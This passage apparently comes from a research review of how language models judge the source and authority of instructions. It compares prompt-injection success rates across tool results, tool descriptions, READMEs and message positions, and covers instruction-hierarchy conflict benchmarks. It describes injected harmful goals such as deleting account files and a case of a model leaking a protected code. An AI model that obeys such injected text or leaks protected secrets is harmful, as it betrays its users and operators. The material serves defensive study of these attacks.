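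$z = (1-w)\,C + w\,r$

$C$ measures how much the words resemble those of users, and $r$ is +1 or −1 depending on the role named after the latest start marker. The weight $w$ sets how much the network relies on structure instead of content. Another setting, $\eta$, determines whether the network treats an imitation marker as a real one. In a conversation without imitation markers, $\eta$ does not affect anything the network computes. A network that trusts imitations therefore computes the same things on all ordinary training data as one that ignores them, so training on that data does not favor the safe one.

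Developers can add attacks to the training data, and the newest closed models mostly resist imitated reasoning. Based on what these models write, Ye and colleagues think the models have learned to distrust their own reasoning and to object when a passage doesn't sound like their thinking, which is still a judgement about style. Ye, again writing as charlescye, suspects that heavy training against attacks makes models give less weight to roles in general. He has noticed that the models that best resist injections also tend to detect tampering with their earlier words, though he calls this anecdotal. He considers reducing the weight of roles a bad solution for safety, because a model that doubts its own reasoning may not act on it, and people who read that reasoning to predict what the model will do would learn less from it.

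## Experiments that move the same text between channels

Researchers can also test how a model treats its sources by moving a sentence to different parts of the input. In the library example, an experimenter could put the same instruction in the opening-hours page, in the description of the tool that fetches the page, or in the reader's question, and count how often the assistant follows it from each place. If the wording, the reader's task and the scoring rule stay the same, any difference between the counts comes from the channel.

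### What else moves with the text

Placement can matter even when nobody is attacking the model. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay under up to 160 rules at once, such as words to include or avoid. The rules went either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. Both sources may set such rules, and nothing else in the input conflicted with them, so a model should follow them equally well from either place. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 6.6 percentage points more of them when they were in the user's message, while Gemini 3.5 Flash followed 8.7 points fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. A gap of a few points between channels is therefore weak evidence that a model trusts one more than the other.

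A larger error arises if moving the text also changes what the model can do. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, gave ten open models harmful instructions, either in the user's message or in text belonging to a tool. An ordinary chat has no tools, so they tested the user's message twice, once without tools and once with the same tools as in the tool-text condition. Qwen3 Next 80B followed 16.0% of the instructions in the user's message without tools, 83.7% of them with tools, and 41.5% of those in tool text. Compared with the chat without tools, the model appears 25.5 points more likely to follow instructions in tool text, but when both conditions include tools, it is 42.2 points more likely to follow those in the user's message.

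Timing is harder to equalise. An agent has every tool's description in its input from the start, but it receives a tool's result only after calling the tool, which it may never do. When an attack placed in a result fails, the model may have ignored the text or never received it.

### Tool results against tool descriptions

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compared injections in tool descriptions with injections in tool results across 13 models from six providers. The study used AgentDojo, which has four suites of simulated tasks covering banking, Slack, travel and general office work. In each task, the attacker controlled a tool that the agent could call. The researchers added the same bytes to either the tool's description or its result, and kept the user's task and the attacker's goal the same. AgentDojo then checked the tool calls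 and the final state of the simulated accounts. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the injected instructions.

| Model | Text in a tool result | Text in a tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Average of all 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

Tool results appear slightly more dangerous on average, but individual models show large differences in both directions. To a company choosing between GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash would look safer by 46 points if the company tested only tool results, as many benchmarks do, but GPT-4.1 would look safer by 68 points if it tested only descriptions.

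Such reversals occurred in 35 of the 78 pairs of models, or 44.9%. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would reverse, so a model's rank on one channel is a very poor guide to its rank on the other. Some reversals reflect small gaps, however. Nine models were weaker against text in results and four against text in descriptions, but for five of the 13 the two rates were within 10 points of each other. A 10-point gap is about the size of the effect Eliav found with harmless rules.

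To check whether the channel really affects models differently, Sakib and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to all 6,830 attempts:

$\log \dfrac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{channel}} + \beta_{\text{suite}} + \beta_{\text{goal}} + \beta_{\text{model}\times\text{channel}}$

Here $p$ is the probability that the attack succeeds. The last term lets the effect of moving the text vary by model, rather than changing the odds of success by the same factor in every model. It adds 12 parameters, which improved the usual measure of fit by 1,036, compared with about 12 expected from useless parameters. Differences between models in which attacks succeeded depended more on the attacker's goal than on the channel.

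The wording of the attack may favour tool descriptions over tool results. Sakib and colleagues used a single template, which presents the attacker's goal as something the agent must do before it can use the tool properly. This makes more sense in a description, which the agent reads beforehand, than in a result, which arrives afterwards. The agent may also never read the result. These two factors may exaggerate the attack's greater success through descriptions on Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, but they can't explain why it succeeded more often through results on nine other models.

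### How stable a model's weaker channel is

If the weaker channel is a lasting trait of a model, tests on one kind of work should predict it on another. Sakib and colleagues picked each model's weaker channel from its results on three test suites and checked the choice on the fourth. The choice was right in 76.9% of the 52 cases, but with only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from 59.6% to 92.3%. Always picking tool results would have been right in 31 cases, or about 60%, which is at the bottom of that interval. The evidence for a lasting trait is therefore suggestive but not strong. Predicting a model's weaker channel from the results of other providers' models worked less well than always picking tool results.

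A model's preference could also reverse in a different setting. In a small experiment outside AgentDojo, with 20 attempts per model and channel, Gemini-3-Flash again followed instructions in descriptions (100%) but not in results (0%), and GPT-4.1 again followed those in results more often (100% against 50% in descriptions). Llama-3.3-70B, which in AgentDojo had been more vulnerable to instructions in results, here followed 75% of those in descriptions and 25% of those in results.

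Syed and Yasaei also compared descriptions with results, and nine of their ten models followed descriptions more often. Three models appear in both studies, and all three lean in opposite directions:

| Model | Result (Sakib) | Description (Sakib) | Result (Syed) | Description (Syed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 5% | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42% | 31% | 8% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 51% | 47% | 1% | 53% |

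Part of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions themselves. Syed and Yasaei kept each instruction identical when they moved it between the user's message and the tool, but they used one set of 50 cases for descriptions and another set of 24 for results. The description set was more persuasive even in the user's message, where its instructions succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 35% for the result set. In tool text, the rates fell to 50% and 12%. Descriptions therefore kept about two thirds of the effect that the same words had in the user's message, while results kept about a third. Descriptions still have an advantage by this measure, but it is much smaller than in the raw rates.

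### Thirty-six places, counted only when read

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, removed the doubt about whether the agent had read the text. They counted an injection only if its exact words appeared in material the agent had retrieved, so their rate is

$\text{ASR}(\text{place}) = P(\text{attack succeeds} \mid \text{injection read}, \text{place}).$

The researchers also wanted agents to encounter many kinds of material in one task, so they joined short tasks from existing benchmarks into 30 longer ones. These form three testbeds, for coding, tool use and office workflows, with 36 places for an injection, including source code, restaurant reviews and the memo line of a bank transfer. The researchers tested eight agents on 24 harmful goals, with the same text around each goal.

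In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed instructions in documentation (a README and a TODO file) 2.6 times as often as instructions in code or data files. The table shows the rates for six of the seven goals, with the user's prompt and a tool description for comparison. GPT-5.4 hardly ever pursued the seventh goal, visiting a risky website and following its instructions, wherever the instruction was placed.

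| Place | List every file | Add an insecure database query | Copy the account file | Write biased selection code | Add a destructive shortcut | Delete the account file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 66% |
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TODO | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
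| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0% |

Nearly all of documentation's advantage comes from the first two goals, listing files and adding a database function, which are ordinary chores in a software project that a README might well ask for. For the biased code, the order reverses, with a rate of 10% from code files and zero from the README, though these rates are too low to support a firm conclusion. If GPT-5.4 gave each kind of file a fixed level of authority, the files should rank in the same order for every goal. Its response seems to depend on whether the request fits the place where it appears.

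An injection's position within a file or message also mattered. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o followed 51.2% of injections at the end of a text and 39.5% of those at the start. GPT-5.4 followed 5.7% at the end and 2.3% at the start in the workflow tasks, but the rates were nearly the same in coding, at 13.0% and 12.6%. Guo, Liu and colleagues suggest that text at the end has more influence because it is closer to the agent's next action.

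Agents may only seem to trust some places more because they read them later. To test this, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on one workflow task with four sources, using all 24 possible reading orders, for a total of 1,440 runs. Success rates showed no trend from the first source read to the last. They varied somewhat more between sources, from 6.9% for Slack to 1.4% for the issue tracker Jira. File length did not explain the differences in the coding tasks either, since longer files had only slightly lower rates and the trend could easily be due to chance.

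The places where injections worked best differed between agents. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to injections in web pages, local files and reviews, whereas Gemini-3.1-Pro was more vulnerable to those in shared documents and calendar entries. Grok-4.6 and GPT-5 mini, like GPT-5.4, were most vulnerable to injections in documentation. Gemini-3.1-Pro opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of its coding runs, so its high rates for those files are based on very few cases. If researchers had counted unread injections as failed attacks, these files would have looked like its safest.

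Checking whether a model read the injection also helps explain one result from Sakib and colleagues. GPT-5.4 followed none of the instructions they put in tool results, but this could have been because it never called the attacker's tool. In the tool-use testbed that Guo, Liu and colleagues built from AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 followed only 0.3% of the injections it had read, so it does resist instructions in tool results. However, it followed 29.4% of those that Sakib and colleagues put in tool descriptions.

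The most robust agents followed so few injections that there was hardly any difference between channels to measure. GPT-5.6 followed 0.6% of injections in coding and none elsewhere, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed less than 3% in the workflow tasks and none elsewhere. These results could mean that the models treated all sources without authority equally, or that they recognised the fixed text as an attack. The researchers' own follow-up shows that a fixed text can miss weaknesses that other attacks exploit. They trained another model to write injections against GPT-4o and then used it on GPT-5.4 in 30 new situations. It succeeded in 33.3% of them, while three standard attack texts in the same places all failed.

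### Ignored more often than refused

In the tool-use tasks, agents sometimes read an injected instruction but didn't carry it out. Guo, Liu and colleagues sorted these cases into three groups, depending on whether the agent refused openly, just continued with its task, or tried to comply and failed.

| What the agent did | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the instruction | 81.3% | 66.8% |
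| Refused it openly | 0.7% | 33.2% |
| Tried to comply and failed | 18.0% | 0.0% |

A refusal suggests that the model recognised an attack. Silently ignoring the injection fits role perception better, because a model that treats a web page purely as information has nothing to refuse. However, a model might also ignore an injected line because it gave the line little weight during a long task. GPT-4o ignored most of the attacks that failed, but it followed 43.6% of the injections it read in these tasks, so ignoring most failed attacks is no sign of reliable perception. GPT-5.4's higher share of refusals suggests that part of its resistance comes from recognising attacks.

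### When unequal treatment is right

Treating channels unequally is inconsistent only if they should have equal authority. Under OpenAI's rules, a tool description usually has the authority of the system or developer message that contains it, and a tool result has none. By those rules, GPT-5.4 is right to give more weight to tool descriptions than to results, and its near-equal treatment of descriptions and the user's prompt in the coding tasks is roughly right.

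Coding agents show how strong this deference can be. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small software projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. The model receives the instruction file in a user message and the code as a tool result when the agent opens it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI each added a feature to every project, and they followed the instruction file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the contradiction in all but one of its 80 runs, yet it usually did what the file asked anyway. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI also converted the old code to the file's convention, and in 17 of these the project's original tests then failed.

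Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's personal instructions, giving existing code precedence over documentation. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The agents could evidently read and follow either source, and a plain statement about precedence changed which one they usually followed. Xu and Wu attribute the original preference to the channel, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the channel's effect. The instruction file contains commands and the code does not, so they also differ in wording. Delivering the same file as a tool result would separate the two explanations.

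In normal use, agents need to take such files seriously. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of public software projects, found that 98.2% of those with agent instructions include at least one rule. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that agents follow these instructions more often than not, though they follow some consistently and others never. A model trained to be useful on such projects would have good reason to expect instructions in documentation.

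This may explain GPT-5.4's preference for the README. The file's name and purpose can account for the difference, but the tool tag cannot, because the agent opens a README and a data file with the same kind of tool call and both arrive under a tool tag. The user's prompt in these tasks also told the agent to look through any documentation before starting, which gives it some reason to consult the README but not permission to obey whatever it contains. Using a file's name this way is compatible with a consistent account of sources, and OpenAI asks its models to do it.

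Even so, a source can have authority over one matter and not another. A tool's description should govern how to use the tool, but not whether to delete the account file or whether to give a harmful command a harmless name. GPT-5.4 added the destructive shortcut every time a tool description asked for it, but only 67% of the time when the user did. The formal ranking could justify this difference because it places developers above users, but an outside company may have written the description. In that case, the tag gives the text more authority than its real source deserves.

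Syed and Yasaei tested whether a tool description has less influence when the model cannot use the tool. They showed models a harmful description as part of a catalogue, for a tool that the models could not call, while leaving other tools available. The success rate of the harmful instructions fell from 53.3% to 25.5% in models marketed for agent work, and from 46.1% to 26.3% in the rest. Descriptions therefore have more influence when they explain a usable tool, as they should, but the models still followed about a quarter of the instructions when they could not call the tool.

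Consistency is best judged by comparing sources with equal authority. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o followed 55% to 64% of the injections in web pages and reviews, depending on the kind of goal, but only 19% to 36% of those in emails. Learned deference doesn't explain this gap, because nobody had given a stranger's restaurant review any authority, and an email is at least as likely to contain a request that the user cares about. It also doesn't explain the difference between the start and end of a text, which is an even clearer case because the source is the same and only the position changes.

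### Models that lean the other way

If models defer to tool descriptions because descriptions deserve more authority, they should follow instructions there more often than instructions in tool results. GPT-4.1 did the opposite in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, following 96% of the instructions in tool results and 4% of those in descriptions. GPT-5.4, from the same company, followed descriptions more often. Legitimate authority cannot explain both results unless the two channels deserve opposite rankings in different models.

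One possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 gives more weight to recent text. A tool result arrives just before the next decision, while the descriptions are much further back. The advantage of the end position in GPT-4o fits this idea, but the experiment on reading order found no such pattern in GPT-5.4. None of these studies tested GPT-4.1 with the order changed, so this explanation remains a guess.

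Another possibility is that developers trained the models against attacks on different channels. Injections are usually placed in tool results, so heavy training against them there could produce a model like GPT-5.4, which resists instructions in tool results but often follows them in tool descriptions. A model that had learned a general ranking of descriptions above results would behave the same way, so GPT-5.4's behaviour fits both explanations.

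Syed and Yasaei found some internal evidence that models learn about harmful instructions separately in each channel. They trained probes on either user messages or tool descriptions to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones of similar length. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probes were right 87% to 99% of the time on the channel they were trained on, but only 50% to 80% on the other, where guessing gives 50%. In GPT-OSS 120B, they did no better than guessing on the other channel through most of the network. The two kinds of text also differ in style, so a probe may have learned how harmful text looks in one channel even if the model doesn't represent harm separately for each.

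Syed and Yasaei propose that models learn a graded order of authority among channels. Their results show that any such order differs from the official hierarchy, which puts the system message first. Averaged over the ten models, an instruction succeeded in 65% of attempts when placed in the user's message, 53% in the system message and 41% in tool text. A model may treat the user's message as the current task and the system message as background. That would be a sensible way to read a conversation, but the ranking would then depend partly on what looks like a current request.

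## Tests in which instructions from different sources conflict

A conflict test puts two incompatible instructions from different sources into the same input and counts how often the model follows the one from the higher-ranking source. To account for how hard the instructions are, the test needs a control in which the sources agree or the model gets only one of the instructions. Moving one instruction between channels, by contrast, measures how much influence each channel has.

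### Ten sentences or fewer than five

In an example from *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), the system message requires at least 10 sentences, and the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than 5. A post of 12 sentences follows the system message, a post of 3 follows the user, and a post of 7 follows neither. A program can count the sentences, so nobody has to judge the result.

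The researchers also ran each conflict the other way round, with the short post in the system message and the long one in the user's request. This matters because models have habits. When both rules came in a single message, all six models in the study leaned towards the longer post. Without the swap, they would have looked obedient whenever the system message happened to ask for length. The researchers then calculated a priority adherence ratio, which leaves out replies that follow neither rule:

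$\text{PAR} = \dfrac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$

$R_1$ is the share of replies that follow only the higher-ranking rule, and $R_2$ is the share that follow only the lower-ranking one. Over both versions of a conflict, a model that always wrote long posts would have an $R_1$ of 50%, and one that always obeyed the user would have an $R_1$ of zero.

The full test had 100 writing tasks and six kinds of conflict, over language, capital letters, length and the use of certain words. The table shows how often the models followed the higher-ranking rule.

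| Model | One rule alone | System message against user | Same conflict, with labels and a stated order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 71.4% |

All six models could usually follow each rule on its own, so difficulty explains little of the drop in the middle column. Qwen's priority adherence ratio was 14.4% and Claude's was 23.6%. Choosing at random would give about 50%, so both models systematically favoured the user's rule. They may have responded to the user tag or followed whichever message came last.

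For the last column, the researchers labelled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and added a sentence to the system message that gave the first one precedence. Compliance rose by 24 to 62 percentage points. These models followed a ranking much more often when the text labelled each instruction and stated the order than when they had to infer it from the roles.

### Chief executives, journals and majorities

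In the 2026 version of *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues put both rules in one user message and attributed them to sources of different social standing. In one set, a chief executive required one format and an intern required the other. Another set contrasted a *Nature* article with a personal blog, and a third contrasted 90% of surveyed experts with a minority. The table shows how often three models favoured the source with more standing, among replies that followed exactly one rule.

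| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social label produced a higher score than the system and user roles did. Geng and colleagues conclude that models learn social hierarchies from ordinary text before developers train them on roles, and that the earlier learning has more influence.

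The evidence for this is uneven. The social test varied both the order of the rules and which rule got the higher status, so a model that ignored the labels would score about 50%. Qwen's 54.0% for the executive is barely above that, and Claude, at 32.4%, sided with the intern more often. Only the expert majority moved all three models clearly in the expected direction. The comparison with roles is also imperfect, because the user's rule always came last in the role test, whereas the social test balanced the order.

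Still, the influence of a claimed majority is a problem for any system that relies on roles, since anyone can type that 90% of experts agree. Such a claim bears on whether information is credible, but these models use it to decide which instruction to follow.

*Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes an attempt to strengthen the influence of the system message by steering the model along directions derived from its activations in consensus and system–user conflicts. Steering increased compliance with whichever instruction the model already seemed to prefer, regardless of its role, and random directions did too. The experiment therefore did not isolate a direction for the authority of the system message.

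### The same ranking, one pair at a time

A model that used one general skill to rank all its sources should do about equally well on every pair of roles, provided the tasks were equally hard. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark, allows a rough comparison. It tested 13 models on 3,538 examples and ranked conversation history below the user's message but above tool output. Seven of its nine tasks test conflicts between the system message and the user's message, and the other two test conflicts between the user's message and tool output. The scores below show how well six of the models followed the higher-ranking instruction, averaged over the tasks for each pair.

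| Model | Sources agree (all tasks) | System against user | User against tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 71.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 50.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.1 | 25.8 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.8 | 15.7 | 8.1 |
| Mistral Large | 86.3 | 33.9 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | 85.7 | 51.2 | 36.1 |

Five models did worse when the conflict came from a tool, and Claude 3 Sonnet did better. But scores varied greatly even within a single pair of roles. When the system message conflicted with the user's, GPT-4o scored 99.7 on a classification task and 38.3 on a text generation task. The task made more difference than the pair of roles, so the averages alone can't show that models treat the pairs differently.

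IHEval's two-turn conversations give a cleaner comparison because the formatting rules stay the same. When the system message set the rules and the whole conversation agreed with them, the six models averaged 79.6. The average fell to 59.5 when the user's earlier message contradicted the rules, and to 17.7 when the current message did. When the rules were in the user's current message and the contradiction was in the earlier turn, the models averaged 84.2, almost as high as when the rules were in the current message and nothing contradicted them.

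The official ranking places the system message above the user, and the user's current message above the conversation history. A model that applied this ranking would do well in both cases, but these models did well only when the higher-ranking instruction was also the most recent. Favoring the most recent instruction is sensible when a user changes her mind, but it gives the wrong answer when a user contradicts the system message.

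Tone also affected the results. In the generation tasks, the average score was 50.6 when the system message was strict and the user's conflicting instruction was mild, but 10.4 when the system message was mild and the user's instruction was strict. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a statement of the whole hierarchy to the system message. This barely helped Llama-3.1-70B, whose average rose from 14.0 to 17.1, and lowered several of GPT-4o's scores.

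In *Control Illusion*, by contrast, labels and a stated order raised the same Llama model's score from 14.2% to 75.8%. The hierarchy statement in IHEval ranks roles, so the model still has to work out which role each instruction belongs to, while labeling each instruction removes that step. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that much of the difficulty was in matching instructions to roles.

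### Thirty-two newer configurations

Models have improved a great deal since then. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026) reported on 32 model configurations, each tested five times on 2,688 scenarios. Some scenarios set the user against the system message, and others put the lower-ranking instruction in a tool result. On average, the models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user's task over the tool result in 69.6%. When the instructions did not conflict, the models succeeded in 96.6% of the system-message scenarios and 98.3% of the tool scenarios, so the tool scenarios were not harder in themselves.

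Many of the instructions in tool results, such as the gift-shop line in the library example, do not contradict the user. In their benchmark, McCauley and colleagues still count following them as a failure, even though the standard formula for the instruction hierarchy would permit it.

The gap between the two pairs depends on the kind of rule at stake.

| What the higher-ranking rule protects | System over user | User over tool |
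|---|---|---|
| Language, wording and format | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness of the answer | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Confidential information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which actions the model may take | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| The targets and details of an action | 91.5% | 76.7% |

Models protected confidential information about equally well whether or not the request came from a tool, and resisted unauthorised actions slightly better when it did. The large drop was in format, where the injected instruction usually looks harmless. If models were just worse at recognising tool text, the tool column should be lower in every category. The categories contain different scenarios for each pair, so small differences mean little, but the source alone doesn't easily explain a gap of 35 points for format and 2 for confidentiality. Models may have learned to refuse dangerous requests from tools without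 learning that tools have no authority to give any instructions.

Across the 32 configurations, the two scores correlated at 0.83, a much closer agreement than Sakib and colleagues found between tool results and tool descriptions. A shared skill would explain this correlation, but so would differences in general ability or in how much developers trained their models on conflicts of every kind. Some models depart from the pattern. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tools, and Qwen3 235B scored 60.4% and 5.4%.

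Among the highest-scoring models, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% and 97.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100%. A general skill would produce similar scores like these, but scores this high leave little room for differences to appear. IH-Benchmark also leaves out tool descriptions, the channel where Sakib and colleagues found GPT-5.4 more vulnerable.

### Twelve levels in one message

A model can pass a test with a few fixed roles without a general notion of authority. Four roles form only six pairs, so training can cover each pair separately. The roles also tend to appear in the same places, with the system message first, so a model can use position instead of rank.

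Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind IHEval, removed both shortcuts in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* by ranking each instruction instead of each message. In their benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, every ranked instruction is enclosed in a tag with a privilege number. Under a general rule in the prompt, privilege 1 overrides privilege 2, and so on. All the conflicting instructions are in the same message, so they share a role tag.

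A typical coding task asks for a short Python program and adds 12 instructions about style. One instruction may ask for two-space indentation, another for four spaces and a third for tabs, each with its own rank. The researchers assigned the ranks at random and shuffled the instructions. Twelve levels form 66 pairs, and the order changes with every task, so the model has to read the numbers and compare them. This is a better test of whether a model has a general notion of authority, since a model that has one should apply a ranking it has never seen.

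The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 42.7% of the 853 tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 39.4%. OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels, such as protecting the system prompt. The scoring accounts for part of this difference, because a task counts as solved only if the program works and satisfies every instruction that should prevail. The coding tasks have six such instructions on average. A model that got each one right 92% of the time, independently of the others, would get all six right only 61% of the time ($0.92^6 \approx 0.61$). GPT-5.4 solved about that share of the coding tasks with its reasoning set to high.

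To test the effect of adding levels, the researchers made three versions of the coding tasks with the same number of prevailing instructions. The easiest had 6 levels and no conflicts, the next had 8 levels and 4 conflicts, and the hardest had 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts. Every model was less accurate on the hardest version than on the easiest. The smallest drop was 6.8 points, for a small Qwen model, and the largest was 24.1 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The number of conflicts and the total number of instructions also grew with the number of levels, so the drop reflects all three.

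The way the ranks were written also affected the models' performance. In an alternative format, the instruction with the larger number takes priority, so 82 overrides 61. Switching to this format lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 8 points each on the coding tasks. When Zhang and colleagues then changed each number by at most 3 without altering the order, GPT-5.4's result switched between success and failure on 16.4% of tasks. Some of these switches may be ordinary variation between runs, but the change in numbers would not affect a model that used only their order.

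GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% on ManyIH-Bench with no reasoning and 60.9% with high reasoning effort. It appears to work out the ranking with the same step-by-step reasoning it would use on a puzzle. But the benchmark gives the rank of every instruction in plain text, so a model could do well on it and still mistake a web page for the user.

### Where the process breaks

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) uses models' written reasoning to find where they go wrong in handling conflicting instructions. In the paper, each message can have an instruction part, which the model is expected to act on, and a data part, which it should only process. How a message divides depends on the rest of the conversation.

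Suppose a company's system message forbids sharing project details with outsiders, and an outsider's email asks when the next model will be released. The question is only data to report if the user wants a summary of new emails, but if the user wants the assistant to answer them, it also carries an implied instruction to reveal the date, which conflicts with the system message. The email has the same tool tag and wording in both cases, so a model that sorted text only by its tag could not tell the two cases apart.

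Let $I$ be the set of all instruction parts in the conversation. The instructions the model should follow are

$A = I \setminus \{\, i \in I : \text{some higher-ranking } j \in I \text{ conflicts with } i \,\}$

Unlike the set formula for the instruction hierarchy, this one removes individual instructions and not a role's demands as a whole.

A model can fail to handle conflicting instructions in three ways. It may overlook or misstate an instruction that applies, which Kariyappa and Suh call an identification failure. In a resolution failure, it finds the instructions but wrongly decides which ones to follow. In a realisation failure, it reasons correctly but then writes an answer that contradicts its conclusion.

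The researchers took conflicts between the system message and the user from IHEval and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two instructions. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had another model classify each failure from the reasoning. On formatting rules, when the instructions were close together, Qwen's failures were mostly failures to resolve the conflict correctly. As more exchanges separated the instructions, it increasingly overlooked the system message's rule. Gemma shifted the same way, though it failed less often overall.

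The pattern of failures was different in the safety tasks, in which a user tries to extract a protected code. Qwen's failures were mainly in resolution, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's were mostly in realisation. In one such failure, a model's reasoning stated that the code must not appear in the answer, but the model then rewrote its system instructions as pseudocode for the user, with the code included. As the researchers acknowledge, written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model computes, so these categories describe the reasoning better than they describe the cause of a failure.

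In a simpler test, the system message told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. Gemma kept to English in 61.7% of cases when one exchange separated the two instructions, and in none when eight did. Yet it could still find the English-only rule. When the researchers asked only whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, Gemma was almost always right, even in the longest conversations.

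Kariyappa and Suh used this observation to design two fixes, neither of which requires training. One runs a second copy of the model alongside the first to check the input for conflicts. If it finds one, the system discards the answer in progress, inserts a warning and starts again. This method adds little delay in ordinary use but can't catch realisation failures. The other has the model check its finished draft and rewrite it if necessary, which can catch all three kinds of failure but slows every answer.

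The better of the two cut violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99% in Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. For attacks on GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% when the attacks were fixed but only 45% when they adapted to the defence. On AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks on Gemma fell from 3.69% to zero, with no loss of useful work. The large gains on formatting show that these models often could have followed the ranking but didn't. The weaker result against adaptive attacks suggests that an attacker can manipulate the check as well as the answer.

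### A misread source or an ignored ranking

A conflict score combines two abilities. Suppose a model identifies the sources correctly with probability $a$. When it does, it follows the higher-ranking instruction with probability $b$, and when it doesn't, with probability $c$. Its score is

$S = ab + (1-a)\,c$

If $c$ is zero, a model could score 85% by always respecting the ranking but misreading the source 15% of the time ($a = 0.85$, $b = 1$), or by never misreading the source but ignoring the ranking 15% of the time ($a = 1$, $b = 0.85$). A control without a conflict cannot distinguish these two models, because both would pass it.

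In the *Control Illusion* tests, Llama-3.1-70B pointed out the contradiction in 20.3% of its replies, and 37.7% of those replies still followed only the user's rule. Llama had clearly detected the conflict in these cases, but it may not have registered which rule came from the system message. When GPT-4o pointed out a contradiction, it almost never followed only the user's rule, though about half of those replies satisfied neither rule.

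Tests that add a warning are more informative. In IH-Benchmark's tool scenarios, Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both resisted about 31% of injected instructions when the system message contained no warning about tool output. With a detailed warning, Grok resisted 88.9% and Nova 35.2%. Grok could evidently identify the suspect text once warned, so most of its earlier failures seem to have come from ignoring or lacking a ranking of sources. The warning may also have made it look for suspicious wording, whatever the source. Nova may have had the same ranking problem, or it may have failed to recognize which text came from the tool.

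Other results from the same benchmark suggest that models misread where instructions come from. When the injected instruction was formatted to appear outside the tool's data, the models' average resistance fell from 75.4% to 69.6%. The formatting changed the instruction's apparent source but not its actual rank. Grok, however, resisted the formatted version more often than the plain one.

If a model wrote down where it thought each instruction came from, its reasoning trace could in principle show whether a single failed reply resulted from misattributing a source or from ranking the sources wrongly. Kariyappa and Suh's categories don't record this, because a resolution failure can be either. Separating the two would require measuring the perceived source, for example with role probes, in the same replies that the conflict test scores.

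## Tests of whether a model knows its own words from others'

A more direct way to test whether a model has mistaken the source of a text is to ask it who wrote the text. The simplest case is to ask whether the model wrote it. The distinction matters because a long conversation mixes the model's words with the user's, and the two differ in authority. For example, a user may approve the deletion of a file, but the model may not approve it on the user's behalf.

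Psychologists call the human version of this ability reality monitoring. It means telling what you perceived from what you only imagined, such as whether you locked the door or just thought about it. People do this fairly well but make systematic mistakes. In experiments with word pairs, they often believe they saw a word that they had made up.

### Supplied words and invented words

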